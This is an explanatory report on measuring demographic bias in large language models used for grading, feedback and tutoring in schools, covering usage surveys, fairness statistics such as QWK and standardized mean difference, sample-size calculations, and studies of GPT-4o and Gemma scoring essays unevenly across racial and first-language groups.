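# Ethical evaluation and bias of large language models used in education

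## How schools use language models and what bias means there

A large language model is a computer program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to reply to what a person types. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, teachers have used such programs to plan lessons and to grade and comment on essays. Students have used them to get explanations, to check finished work and, often, to get the answers. Researchers in education and computer science have begun to test whether the programs treat students alike regardless of race, gender, first language or family income, and whether they behave acceptably toward students in general.

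A *foundation model* is a language model, such as GPT or Gemini, that its developer built for general use. A *product* is what a school uses, and it combines a foundation model with the instructions, data, filters and interface that a vendor has added. Results from testing a foundation model alone may not hold for a product that contains it.

### Who uses the models, and for what

About six in ten American teachers use AI in their work. In *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*, Brenan (2026) reported Gallup's finding that 59% of K-12 educators used AI tools in the 2025–26 school year. *Teachers concerned about the impact of AI on students’ critical thinking* (Ipsos, 2026) put the figure at 62%, based on a poll for NPR in April and May 2026. Growth seems to have stopped for now. *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reported that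 educators' use held steady over the past year. Internationally, about one in three teachers across the school systems that the OECD surveyed in 2024 had used AI at work, with around 75% in Singapore and under 20% in France and Japan.

Student use is higher. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) found that 70% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used AI for schoolwork in spring 2026. *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork* (Angelo, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey that put the figure at 54% in autumn 2025. The difference between two separate surveys is a poor measure of growth. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, offers better evidence of a rise because it uses a single panel of middle school, high school and college students. The share using AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to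 62% that December (eSchool News, 2026). Much of this use probably happens out of teachers' sight, since 56% of the teachers Ipsos (2026) polled said their students did not use AI in the classroom on any day of the school week.

*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 95% of 1,054 full-time undergraduates at British universities used AI in some way and 94% used it to help with assessed work. Students from better-off households were more likely to use text generators such as ChatGPT (59%, against 51% of the rest). Groups of students can therefore differ in what they get from AI even if the models treat them all the same.

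Schools apply a model's output to individual students in five ways. In *grading*, the model reads an answer and returns a score, usually against a rubric (a list of criteria with the points for each). There is no firm figure for how common this is. A Gallup poll published by the Walton Family Foundation (2025) put grading with AI at least monthly at 16%, while Education Week (2025) reported 45% for "grading tools" from a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology. Wording may explain much of that gap, because "grading tools" could include software that only totals quiz marks. According to the OECD, a quarter of teachers who used AI in 2024 used it to assess or mark work.

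*Feedback* means written comments intended to help a student revise. In the same international survey, 31% of teachers who used AI had it write text for student feedback or messages to parents (Euronews, 2025). Common Sense Media found that 40% of teenagers who use AI for schoolwork get its feedback on an answer they wrote first.

*Tutoring* is a conversation in which the model explains, questions and hints. Only 14% of those teenagers used a purpose-built AI tutor such as Khanmigo, and 68% used general tools such as ChatGPT. Most students who ask a model to explain something therefore don't have an education vendor's instructions and filters, so testing a general chatbot may be more informative about their use than testing a school product.

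*Choosing material* means picking or rewriting a text, an explanation or an exercise to suit a student. In the 2025 Gallup poll, 28% of teachers used AI at least monthly to modify materials to students' needs, and Euronews reported that 39% of AI-using teachers had AI adjust the difficulty of lesson materials. *Advising* means recommending courses, universities or careers, and figures for it are scarce. Among British undergraduates, 15% used AI for "friendship, company, advice or tackling loneliness", but mostly not for this kind of advice.

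In the NPR poll, 54% of teachers used AI at least one day a week for planning or administration, and 23% did so during lessons. In one US school district covered by the American Institutes for Research's *Teaching With AI* (2026), lesson planning was among the more common uses, and grading and feedback were among the less common. A poor lesson plan affects the whole class, but a teacher sees it first, while a poor grade affects one student. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* (Ash and Senseman, 2026) found that 58% of US public school teachers had no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback, and 69% had none on using it for tutoring. Without guidance, the information a model receives about a student depends a good deal on what one teacher decides to type.

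### One essay's path through a product

MagicSchool, one of the largest AI platforms for American teachers, offers more than 80 tools for tasks such as lesson plans, quizzes and writing feedback. *How Highly Active K-12 Educators Are Using MagicSchool*, a study of its heaviest users by Stanford's SCALE Initiative, describes the records of this use, which contain the tool, the conversation and, for some tools, fields such as grade level. Suppose a seventh-grade teacher uses a writing feedback tool like this for an essay about driverless cars. The details vary by vendor, but the tool processes the essay roughly as follows.

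**The teacher's entry.** The teacher selects the tool, enters the grade level and pastes in the essay. She may add that Maria is still learning English and is easily discouraged. A *demographic cue* is any information that states or suggests a student's group. A *group* is students who share an attribute such as race, gender, first language, disability or family income. The remark about English is an explicit cue because it states Maria's group. Her name is an implicit cue because it only suggests a group. Dialect and the name of a school are also implicit cues.

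Deleting the note and the name would not remove every cue from the essay. In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026) selected 600 student essays that contained gendered words, such as "she" or "mother", and found that those words made up 0.84% of the text. Such words are uncertain evidence of the writer's gender, since boys write about their mothers too, but a model can still respond to them.

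The vendor's product then adds text to the essay that the teacher may never see. This text includes instructions that set the model's role, its tone, the length of the comments and the rubric. The vendor may also attach data, such as sample essays with their scores or Maria's earlier work. Each addition can introduce bias. If fluent native speakers wrote all the sample essays, every student is judged against their writing. If the product attaches stored records, it may bring in cues that the teacher left out. A filter that strips names still leaves dialect as a cue.

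The foundation model receives the instructions, rubric, teacher's note and essay as one long text. The teacher meant her remark about losing heart as a hint about tone, but nothing in this arrangement prevents it from also affecting the score.

The model also brings what it absorbed in training. Chinta, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *FairAIED*, a survey of research on fairness in educational AI, sort biases by origin into data-related, algorithmic and user-interaction biases. They divide the data-related kind further:

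- *Historical bias* comes from records of past inequality. An admissions system that learns from old decisions may favor applicants from certain zip codes and schools because admissions officers once did.
- *Representation bias* comes from data in which some groups scarcely appear, such as a collection of essays almost all by native speakers.
- *Measurement bias* comes from a yardstick that distorts the quality it should measure. Automated essay scorers have given lower scores to essays in African American Vernacular English than to essays in standard American English.

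In the same scheme, algorithmic bias can come from a system's design as well as its data. Design decisions include what the developer rewards during training and which model the vendor chooses.

The foundation model returns comments, perhaps with a score. The product may check or reformat them, and the teacher then decides what to pass on. Her review is a safeguard only if she does it carefully, and Du and colleagues cite research in which teachers tended to forward AI feedback with minimal changes. The teacher can also add user-interaction bias that was not in the model's output, for example by questioning a low score for a student she thinks is able but accepting the same score for another. An error in the score can also affect later decisions, such as which reading text a product picks next for the student.

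### Bias and the harms it does

Bias is a systematic difference in how a model or product treats groups of students, when relevant differences in their work or needs do not explain it. Language models often word their replies differently each time, even for the same essay, so different comments on two students do not prove bias. Du and colleagues therefore submitted 300 essays a second time, unchanged, to measure how much the feedback varies by itself. A difference counts as systematic when it exceeds that ordinary variation and is consistently in the same direction.

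Relevance is harder to settle. If one group's essays offer less evidence for their claims, a lower average score for that group is not by itself a bias in the grader, though it may reflect unequal schooling. Identical treatment is not always the goal either. Comments in simple English may be what a newcomer to the language needs, but they would be condescending to a fluent writer with a Spanish surname. Du and colleagues hold that an unbiased model's feedback should not vary systematically when only gender changes. This standard is easy to accept because a student's gender is no reason to comment differently on a paragraph. For first language or disability, the same standard suits grading better than tutoring, because the same essay should earn the same score, while tutoring is meant to adapt to the learner.

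Biased treatment can hurt students in three ways, one of which is wrongly denying them an opportunity. Chinta and colleagues report research in which recommendation systems suggested advanced courses to minority students less often than to other students. A student who never hears of a course can't take it, and may never know that the system recommended it to others.

Another harm is worse service for some students. The same survey describes essay scorers that were trained mainly on native speakers' essays and were less accurate on essays by students learning English as a second language. Scores that are too high can also be poor service, because a student whose weak essay gets a generous score misses the correction that a classmate gets.

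Stereotyping is harmful even when it does not affect a student's grade or admission. Du and colleagues cite a study of students solving problems together, in which GPT-4o cast males as "agentic leaders" and females as "communal leaders" although the language was identical. A system can also stereotype students and withhold an opportunity at the same time, as when it suggests science courses mainly to boys and steers girls to the humanities.

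The course recommenders and essay scorers in these examples learned from particular sets of school data. A foundation model learns from far broader text, and a vendor then adds instructions. The examples therefore show kinds of harm, but not how often current products cause them.

### Why accuracy on average is not enough

Vendors and researchers often describe a grading model by how frequently it agrees with human graders. A single figure of that sort can hide a large failure. Imagine 1,000 essays, of which native speakers wrote 900 and English language learners (ELLs), students whom their school has designated as still learning English, wrote 100. Let the model match the teacher's score on 90% of the native speakers' essays and on 60% of the ELLs' essays. Its overall accuracy is

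0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87%,

which sounds respectable. Had the model been wrong about every single ELL, the figure would still be 81%. The smaller the group, the less its treatment shows in the average.

Separate accuracy figures for each group are better, but they don't show the direction of the errors. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time in both groups, but each error adds a point to a native speaker's score or takes a point from an ELL's. On average, native speakers gain 0.2 points and ELLs lose 0.2, a shift of 0.4 points in native speakers' favor. Researchers have statistics that detect such shifts.

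A model that matches human scores is only as fair as those scores. If teachers marked students down for using a dialect, a model that reproduces their scores exactly will have perfect accuracy and the same bias.

### What ethical evaluation adds

*Ethical evaluation* means judging whether a model or product behaves acceptably toward students. Bias is only one part of it, since a tutor can be unbiased and still give every student the same wrong explanation of fractions. Ethical evaluation also covers correctness, safety (how a tutor replies to a child who mentions self-harm, for example), benefit to learning, privacy, and the vendor's openness about how it built and tested the product.

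A student who gets a correct answer from a chatbot may still learn nothing. Common Sense Media cites a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues with high school students, in which general-purpose AI could harm learning, while models designed to tutor led to higher grades and better retention.

These aims can also conflict. Maria's teacher protects her privacy by leaving out her name and first language, but anyone who later checks whether the product serves English learners as well as it serves their classmates will need to know which students were English learners.

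## How bias is measured

Researchers test a grading model for bias in two main ways. In a *group comparison*, they compare the model's scores with human scores on real work by students whose groups they know. This measures what happens to actual students, but it depends on human scores that people trust. In a *matched-input audit*, they give the model the same work several times and change only the demographic cue or the writing style. The audit can trace a difference in scores to that one change, although the cue it tests is artificial.

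### Real students or altered essays

Comparing groups requires human scores because a gap between two groups' averages may reflect a real difference in their work. In *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring*, Madnani, Loukina and colleagues (2017) call a test unfair when differences in scores come from something other than the skills it covers. People whose first language uses the Roman alphabet, for example, have a legitimate advantage on an English test because familiarity with the alphabet is relevant to understanding English.

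Researchers use the human score as a proxy for the quality of the work, subtract it from the model's score, and compare the difference across groups. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014) did this for e-rater, an essay scorer older than today's language models, on a graduate admissions test. Its average scores were almost identical to those of human raters for most groups by gender, ethnicity and country of origin.

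A group comparison covers everything in the students' writing at once, including dialect, spelling, length and topic, so it can't show which of these produced a gap. It also requires essays with both human scores and demographic data. PERSUADE, a public collection of over 25,000 argumentative essays by US students, is one of the few large sources.

In a matched-input audit, a researcher might submit the same essay with and without a note that the student is learning English. Since nothing else changes, a consistent difference in the scores must come from the note. The audit needs no human score, because it compares the model's own scores with each other. But if the note raises the score from 3 to 4, the audit doesn't show which score the essay deserves.

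The artificial cue is a bigger problem. Few teachers would type "the writer is Black" above an essay, and a model may respond quite differently to that sentence than to a real student's dialect. Names are more natural, but one name can suggest race, social class and age at once.

Whether a change in style, such as added typos, should affect an essay's score depends on the rubric. Debelak and Ziegler (2026), in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, suggest adding about ten random typos to an essay to check that the score stays stable, and about fifty to check that it falls. An auditor who rewrites an essay in a dialect must first decide whether the rubric grades standard grammar.

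Auditors also need a baseline for how much a model's output varies when the input stays the same. Du and colleagues got one by submitting essays twice. For scores, Debelak and Ziegler recommend submitting the same text repeatedly and calculating the spread.

### Agreement and average difference

Simple percentage agreement treats a 1 in place of a 5 as no worse than a 4 in place of a 5. *Quadratic weighted kappa* (QWK) squares each disagreement, so an error of two points counts four times as much as an error of one. With M for the model's score and H for the human score,

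QWK = 1 − (average squared difference between M and H) ÷ (average squared difference if the same scores were paired at random).

A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation of an open-source program for checking automated scores, gives an equivalent form:

QWK = 2 × Cov(M, H) ÷ [Var(M) + Var(H) + (mean of M − mean of H)²].

Here Var is the variance, which measures how widely scores spread, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much the two sets of scores rise and fall together.

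QWK has no direction, so it can't show whether a model is too harsh or too generous. The *standardized mean difference* (SMD) can:

SMD = (mean of M − mean of H) ÷ SD(H).

SD is the standard deviation. An SMD of −0.20 means the model's average is a fifth of a standard deviation below the human average. Researchers calculate the SMD for all students and then within each group.

The usual limits come from *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, by Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012) of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organization. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) summarizes how testing programs apply them. QWK should be at least 0.70, where the model accounts for roughly half of the variance in scores, and less than 0.10 below the QWK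 between two human raters. The overall SMD should be smaller than 0.15 in either direction. For a single group, an SMD beyond 0.10 warrants a closer look.

These limits are conventions. Williamson and colleagues wrote their guidelines for high-stakes tests on which automated scoring complements human scoring, not for a teacher who lets a product grade alone. The 0.10 limit also does not mark the point where harm begins. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.85 points, a group reaches that limit when about 9 in 100 of its students lose a whole point. The limits are still widely used. WestEd's *Machines Imitating Humans* gives 0.10 as an example of a threshold for each student group, and the Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* used both QWK and the SMD to evaluate scoring of the state's tests.

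QWK and the SMD apply only to scores. For comments, conversations and recommendations, researchers use other tools, such as word-frequency analysis, rank-biserial correlation and Mean Absolute Bias.

### A high QWK with one group marked down

Suppose 900 native speakers and 100 ELLs write essays, and human graders score them from 1 to 5. The native speakers receive 100 twos, 350 threes, 350 fours and 100 fives. The ELLs receive 40 twos, 40 threes and 20 fours.

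The model gives the wrong score to 180 essays by native speakers, always by one point. These errors are split equally between essays that humans scored 3 and essays they scored 4, and at each score half are too high and half too low. The model also gives the wrong score to 40 essays by ELLs, all one point too low. These make up two in five of the ELL essays at each human score.

| | Essays | Mean human score | Mean model score | QWK | SMD |
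|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 900 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| ELLs | 100 | 2.80 | 2.40 | 0.74 | −0.47 |
| All students | 1,000 | 3.43 | 3.39 | 0.87 | −0.05 |

The model lowers the scores of 40% of the ELLs by one point, and their SMD is almost five times the limit for a group. This problem is not visible in the overall results, where the QWK of 0.87 is far above the minimum of 0.70 and the SMD is well within the limit of 0.15. A vendor who published only these two numbers would appear to have a good product. Reporting QWK for each group would not have revealed the problem either, because the ELLs' QWK of 0.74 is also above the minimum.

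Every difference in the table is divided by the standard deviation of all the human scores, which is 0.85. A common alternative is to convert the model's scores and the human scores separately to standard units (distance from their own average, in standard deviations) before subtracting. The ELLs' SMD is −0.25 by that method. Both this figure and the table's are outside the limit, but in a closer case only one might be. The alternative also cancels any harshness that applies equally to everybody, so a model that marked every student a point too low would have an SMD of zero in every group. RSMTool's developers adopted it after finding that an older formula for group differences was very sensitive to how the scores were distributed. Two studies' SMDs are comparable only if the researchers calculated them the same way.

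### Three measures that can conflict

A single SMD for each group can mix several kinds of unfairness. Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, therefore proposed three separate measures. Each is a share of variance, from 0 upward, that students' group explains:

- *Overall score accuracy* uses the squared error, (M − H)². A high value means that the model is less accurate for some groups than for others.
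- *Overall score difference* uses the error with its sign, M − H. A high value means that the model scores some groups higher or lower than human graders do.
- *Conditional score difference* also uses M − H, but only after accounting for the human score. A high value means that students with the same human score get different model scores depending on their group.

All three would flag the model in the worked example. The average squared error is 0.20 for native speakers and 0.40 for ELLs. The average error is zero for native speakers and −0.4 for ELLs, and it is also −0.4 among ELLs with a human score of two, three or four.

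Loukina and colleagues used 26,710 recorded answers from 4,452 people taking a test of spoken English, with equal numbers of native speakers of Arabic, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. Human raters had scored the answers from 1 to 4. The researchers simulated a scorer that had no information about anyone's native language by adding random noise to the human scores. The simulated scores correlated with the human scores at 0.83.

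This scorer still exceeded the SMD limit for two groups, German speakers (−0.13) and Japanese speakers (+0.11). Noise caused both differences, because the best prediction from noisy evidence is closer to the average than the evidence suggests, so high scores come down and low scores go up. German speakers had the highest human average of the six groups, 3.35, and the scorer lowered it to 3.16. Japanese speakers had the lowest, and the scorer raised it. When the researchers drew a sample with the same distribution of human scores in every group, all the SMDs fell below 0.02. A matched-input audit of native language would not have detected a problem, because the scorer gives identical answers the same score whoever gave them.

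Another simulated scorer had the opposite fault. It used only each person's native country and the country where they took the test, so it gave everyone roughly the average score for people from the same place. Its overall score difference was close to zero, with native language explaining 0.2% of the variance in error, but its conditional score difference was 20.7%. An excellent speaker from Japan would lose points because of their country, and a weak speaker from Germany would gain them, though both groups' averages would stay about right.

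The conflict also appeared in a working speech scorer. Loukina and colleagues compared three versions of it: a standard one, one with a separate model for each native language, and one without the speech features that varied most by native language among people with equal scores.

| Version of the scorer | Correlation with human scores | Overall score difference | Conditional score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
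| Standard | 0.71 | 1.7% | 6.2% |
| Separate model for each language | 0.72 | not significant | 13.5% |
| Fewer language-linked features | 0.67 | 4.5% | 3.0% |

Each fix improved one measure and worsened the other. Even the direction of a bias could depend on the measure. The standard version appeared to put German speakers at a disadvantage to Spanish speakers overall, but it gave them an advantage among people with the same human score.

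According to Loukina and colleagues, a scorer can satisfy all three measures if it predicts human scores perfectly or if every group has the same distribution of human scores. Schools can rarely rely on either condition. The researchers consider no measure more important in principle. For a teacher grading a class, though, the conditional score difference seems the best guide, because it comes closest to the rule that equal work should earn equal marks. The overall difference matters more for comparing group averages, for instance before and after a school switches from human to automated grading.

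The measures also suggest different fixes. The noisy scorer needs to be more accurate for very strong and very weak answers. It has no flaw in how it handles German accents, but a developer who saw only the German speakers' SMD might look for one.

Debelak and Ziegler describe a related choice between *separation* and *sufficiency*. Separation means that among students of equal skill, the model's score is unrelated to group. The conditional score difference tests this, using the human score as a proxy for skill. Sufficiency means that among students with equal model scores, skill is unrelated to group. A teacher who assumes that a product's score of 3 means the same for every student is relying on sufficiency. The noisy scorer satisfies separation but not sufficiency, because a German speaker with a 3 is likely to be more skilled than a Japanese speaker with the same score.

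These measures work for both language models and older scorers. Measurement Incorporated's *Research & Expertise* describes a study that applied all three to essay scores from GPT-4o.

### Human scores as a yardstick

Every group comparison treats the human score as correct, but human graders disagree a good deal. Madnani and colleagues list fatigue, inexperience and the rater's language background among the factors that affect scores. In the speaking test, two raters' scores for the same answers correlated at only 0.66.

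Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, had two certified raters score responses to four writing tasks by 30 American college students learning Chinese. The QWK between the raters was 0.68, 0.57, 0.68 and 0.87, so on three of the four tasks their agreement was below the minimum that models have to meet. On one of those three tasks, GPT-4o's QWK was 0.74 with one rater and 0.48 with the other. This may be partly because the rater it matched more closely had also prepared the models' scoring guidance. With only 30 students, these figures are imprecise, but a model can pass or fail depending on which rater's scores are used as the standard.

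Random disagreement among raters is the easier problem, because statistics can correct for it. ETS researchers use the *proportional reduction in mean-squared error* (PRMSE), which compares the model with an estimate of the *true score*, T, the average that an essay would receive from a great many raters:

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared difference between M and T) ÷ Var(T).

Estimating T requires some essays with two human scores. The correction can change a model's evaluation. Casabianca and colleagues report that, on one test question, an automated scorer had a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01, both excellent, but a PRMSE of only 0.25.

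No such correction removes a bias that the raters share, like marking down a dialect, because the true score contains it too. A model that ignored the dialect would then appear to favor the students who use it. Lane (2023), in *Validity, Fairness, and Technology-Based Assessment*, therefore argues that human scoring needs its own evidence of validity and fairness before anyone builds an automated scorer on it. She recommends having raters think aloud as they score, to check that they apply the rubric accurately to work from every relevant group. Studies that report only how well a model agrees with human graders lack this evidence.

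### How many students a test needs

A small study can easily miss a real bias. The chance that a study detects a difference of a given size is its *power*, and researchers usually aim for 80%. They also usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when no difference exists. To compare the averages of two independent groups of equal size, the number of students needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²,

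where d is the difference in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a difference of 0.10, the flagging limit for a group, n is about 1,570. Halving the difference quadruples the number, to almost 6,300. With 100 ELLs and 900 native speakers, a study has 80% power only for differences of about 0.30 or more.

The figure of 1,570 is for comparing raw scores. Researchers who compare the model's errors (M − H) need fewer students, because errors usually vary less than scores do. With the spread of errors in the worked example, about 480 students in each group would be enough to detect a gap of 0.10.

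Pairing saves far more. In a matched-input audit, each essay serves as its own comparison. Most of the variation in scores comes from some essays being better than others, and that variation disappears when a researcher subtracts one score for an essay from another score for the same essay. If r is the correlation between the two sets of scores, the number of essays needed is

n = 2 × (1 − r) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d².

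With a correlation of 0.90, about 157 essays are enough to detect a difference of 0.10, compared with 3,140 students split between two independent groups. The essays have to be different, because submitting one essay 157 times would give a precise result for that essay but very little information about others.

A finding of "no significant difference" means little without the sample size. It is reassuring only if the study also rules out differences large enough to matter, for example by showing that the whole confidence interval lies between −0.10 and +0.10.

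Testing many attributes creates the opposite risk, that of false alarms. If a model is perfectly fair and a researcher runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An audit of ten names on four models with three sets of instructions has 120 results, and about six of them would look significant by chance. Debelak and Ziegler also urge researchers to test combinations of attributes, such as girls who speak Spanish at home. This is sensible because a bias against them may not show among girls or Spanish speakers in general, but it requires more tests and makes each group smaller.

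The simplest protection is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a result counts only if a fair model would produce it less than 0.25% of the time. Detecting a difference of 0.10 then requires almost 3,000 students in each group, up from 1,570.

Flagging limits cause false alarms when groups are small. If the standard deviation of a model's errors is half that of the scores, a group of 25 students will exceed the 0.10 limit about one time in three even when the model is fair to them. *An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (2025) proposes a test designed to work reliably with small samples. A simpler safeguard is to repeat any flagged comparison on new essays, since a chance result will seldom recur.

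## Gaps between groups when models grade real essays

Language models agree moderately well with human graders, but agreement varies widely. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies and found that most agreement figures (QWK or correlations) were between 0.30 and 0.80. Many models therefore miss the usual minimum QWK of 0.70. The reviewers did not calculate an average because the studies used different statistics and some reported only their best result. Agreement tended to be higher with newer models, detailed rubrics and sample essays. In one study, ChatGPT's QWK rose from 0.14 to 0.53 when the researchers added sample essays to its instructions.

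### Weak essays go up, strong essays go down

*Score compression* is the tendency of models to score weak essays higher than human graders do and strong essays lower. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 mark 50 first-year bioscience essays from a British university. The models' overall marks were often close to the academics' but generally higher, a result reported in Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026). The models also used a narrower range of marks, and tended to raise the marks of low-scoring essays and lower those of high-scoring ones.

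Part of this compression is a statistical effect. Only one academic marked each essay, so some essays got top marks because their marker was generous. Any second marker, human or machine, would on average give those essays lower marks. But a second human's marks should be about as widely spread as the first's, and the models' marks varied significantly less, so the narrower spread comes from the models.

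Models from 2026 have the same tendency. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* describes a test of three leading models on over 750 psychology essays from three British universities. *AI与人* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They took a few points off essays that humans had marked at 75 and added a few to essays marked at 50. The University of Cambridge reported that the models agreed with human markers on the degree band for 35% to 63% of essays, depending on the university, and were too sensitive to length and range of vocabulary.

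Compression can open a gap between groups even if the model treats every essay alike, as happened to German and Japanese speakers with Loukina and colleagues' noisy scorer. If model scores rise by only b points for each point on the human scale, a group's extra loss compared with the average student is

(1 − b) × (group's human average − overall human average).

A negative result is a gain.

### An extra deduction for Asian American students

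In 2024, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had GPT-4o, now an old model, score 13,121 essays by US students in grades 8 to 12 on a scale from 1 to 6. GPT-4o had the human graders' scoring guide but no sample essays and no information about the students' race. Its average score was 2.8, compared with 3.7 from the human graders. Asian American students averaged 3.2 from GPT-4o and 4.3 from the humans, a gap of 1.1 points. The gap was about 0.9 points for White, Black and Hispanic students. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, covered a draft of the study, and the result became a warning to schools.

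Compression could produce this extra penalty, as some arithmetic shows. (It is an illustration, not a finding of the study.) Asian American students' human average was 0.6 points above the overall average. If GPT-4o's scores rose by 0.67 points for each human point, the group would lose an extra

(1 − 0.67) × 0.6 = 0.2 points,

and its average would be 2.8 + 0.67 × 0.6 = 3.2, as reported. The 0.67 is an assumption that makes the numbers fit, so the match shows only that compression could be enough. GPT-4o did avoid top scores: it gave three sixes, and the humans gave 732.

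Compression explains the other groups' results less well, because it should have lowered scores less for groups with low averages. *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts* (Badola, Zhang and Li, 2026), a later ETS study, used the other half of the PERSUADE collection. In its training essays, human raters gave Black students an average score of 2.6 and white students 3.1. If the gap was similar in Johnson and Zhang's half, compression of this strength would have lowered Black students' scores by about 0.17 points less than white students' scores, yet both groups lost about 0.9 points. Essay length may have lowered Black students' scores, since their essays averaged 366 words in Badola and colleagues' data, compared with 436 for white students. But length can't explain the Asian American penalty, because Asian American students wrote the longest essays, averaging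 463 words.

Johnson and Zhang told The Hechinger Report that they did not know the cause. The reporter wondered whether the shortage of sixes had hurt a high-achieving group, but in the article Johnson and Zhang neither proposed compression as the cause nor ruled it out. A direct test would compare Asian American students with others who had the same human score.

The right correction depends on what causes the extra penalty. Adding 0.9 points to every score would correct GPT-4o's harshness but leave that penalty in place. Stretching the scores would remove the penalty if compression caused it. With the numbers above, stretching brings the Asian American average back to 3.7 + (3.2 − 2.8) ÷ 0.67 ≈ 4.3. But it also makes random errors in the scores about 50% larger, and a school would need many human-scored essays to work out how much to stretch.

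The penalty also seems to depend on the instructions and the essays. In *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, a 2025 study for the Learning Agency, Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues gave GPT-4o a sample essay for each score and the percentage of essays that receive it. On about 5,200 essays by US students, its average score for Asian American and Pacific Islander students did not differ significantly from the human average. GPT-4o still tended to give threes and fours, and it gave no sixes. But fewer than 1% of these essays deserved a six, compared with 5.6% in Johnson and Zhang's collection, so the lack of sixes affected far fewer students.

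Burleigh and colleagues concluded that demographic bias was minimal, but they treated a difference as meaningful only if it was at least half a standard deviation, five times the usual limit for flagging a group. Only the gap between Black and Asian American students, at 0.71 standard deviations, met that threshold. This gap was measured only in GPT-4o's scores, and human graders had also scored Black students lower, so it isn't evidence that the model added any bias. The smaller gaps by ELL status (0.34), family income (0.38) and gender (0.08) were also measured only in GPT-4o's scores and aren't evidence of added bias either.

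### Can a model tell who wrote an essay?

A model given only an essay can treat groups differently only if their writing differs. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2025), a study from Monash University in Australia, tested whether GPT-4o could infer students' gender and first language from 5,592 PERSUADE essays on six topics. GPT-4o also scored the same essays in separate sessions.

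GPT-4o answered "uncertain" about gender for 92% of essays, and was right about 92% of the rest. It guessed whether the writer was a native speaker for 99% of essays and was right about 82% of the time. Native speakers wrote 90% of the essays, so a program that always answered "native" would have done better. GPT-4o beat that strategy only on the topic of distance learning (86% against 75%), which had two-thirds of all the non-native writers.

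In an earlier study, *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024) trained an older language model, XLNet, to score PERSUADE essays and then checked whether its internal features also predicted students' groups. The features predicted them weakly or not at all. The exception was again the distance-learning essays, where the features predicted ELL status well (a kappa of 0.75).

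When GPT-4o had correctly guessed a writer's first language, its average scoring error was 0.21 points larger for non-native than for native speakers. When it had guessed wrongly or not at all, the error was 0.04 points smaller for non-native speakers. Yang and colleagues do not define the sign of the error in their analysis, so their results don't show whether non-native speakers' scores were too high or too low. They found almost no gender bias, with errors about 0.06 points larger for girls.

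This association does not show that recognizing a non-native speaker makes GPT-4o score worse, because an essay full of unusual English is easy to recognize as a non-native speaker's and may also be hard to score. On one topic, mandatory extracurricular activities, the association was reversed, but only 60 non-native speakers wrote about it.

### Eleven first languages

The largest test of first-language bias used 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for people who want to study abroad. For *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) further trained Gemma 3, a Google model that anyone can download, on 480 human-scored essays about other topics. The public data give only a low, medium or high band for each TOEFL essay, not the human score. Gemma's bands matched these 78% of the time, with a QWK of 0.70. It also compressed the scores, placing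 42% of low essays and 27% of high essays in the medium band.

Gayed then compared essays that human raters had placed in the same band. The offset in the table is how many standard deviations above or below the band's average Gemma scored a language group.

| First language | Offset | Essays in the high band |
|---|---|---|
| German | +0.55 | 61% |
| French | +0.32 | 42% |
| Hindi | +0.29 | 58% |
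| Spanish | +0.11 | 42% |
| Turkish | −0.01 | 36% |
| Italian | −0.01 | 28% |
| Telugu | −0.10 | 32% |
| Chinese | −0.23 | 25% |
| Arabic | −0.24 | 18% |
| Japanese | −0.34 | 17% |
| Korean | −0.34 | 23% |

Within each band, speakers of the four European languages scored 0.21 to 0.33 points higher than speakers of the three East Asian languages. When humans had put an essay in the high band, Gemma did the same for 86% of essays by German speakers but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers.

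The 480 training essays do not seem to explain the gaps. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote almost the same number of them, yet their offsets have opposite signs. Gayed leaves two explanations open. Gemma may penalize features of East Asian writers' English that the rubric does not count, or the three bands may be too coarse to show real differences in quality. If most German essays in the high band deserve a 5 and most Japanese ones a 4, an accurate model will score the German ones higher.

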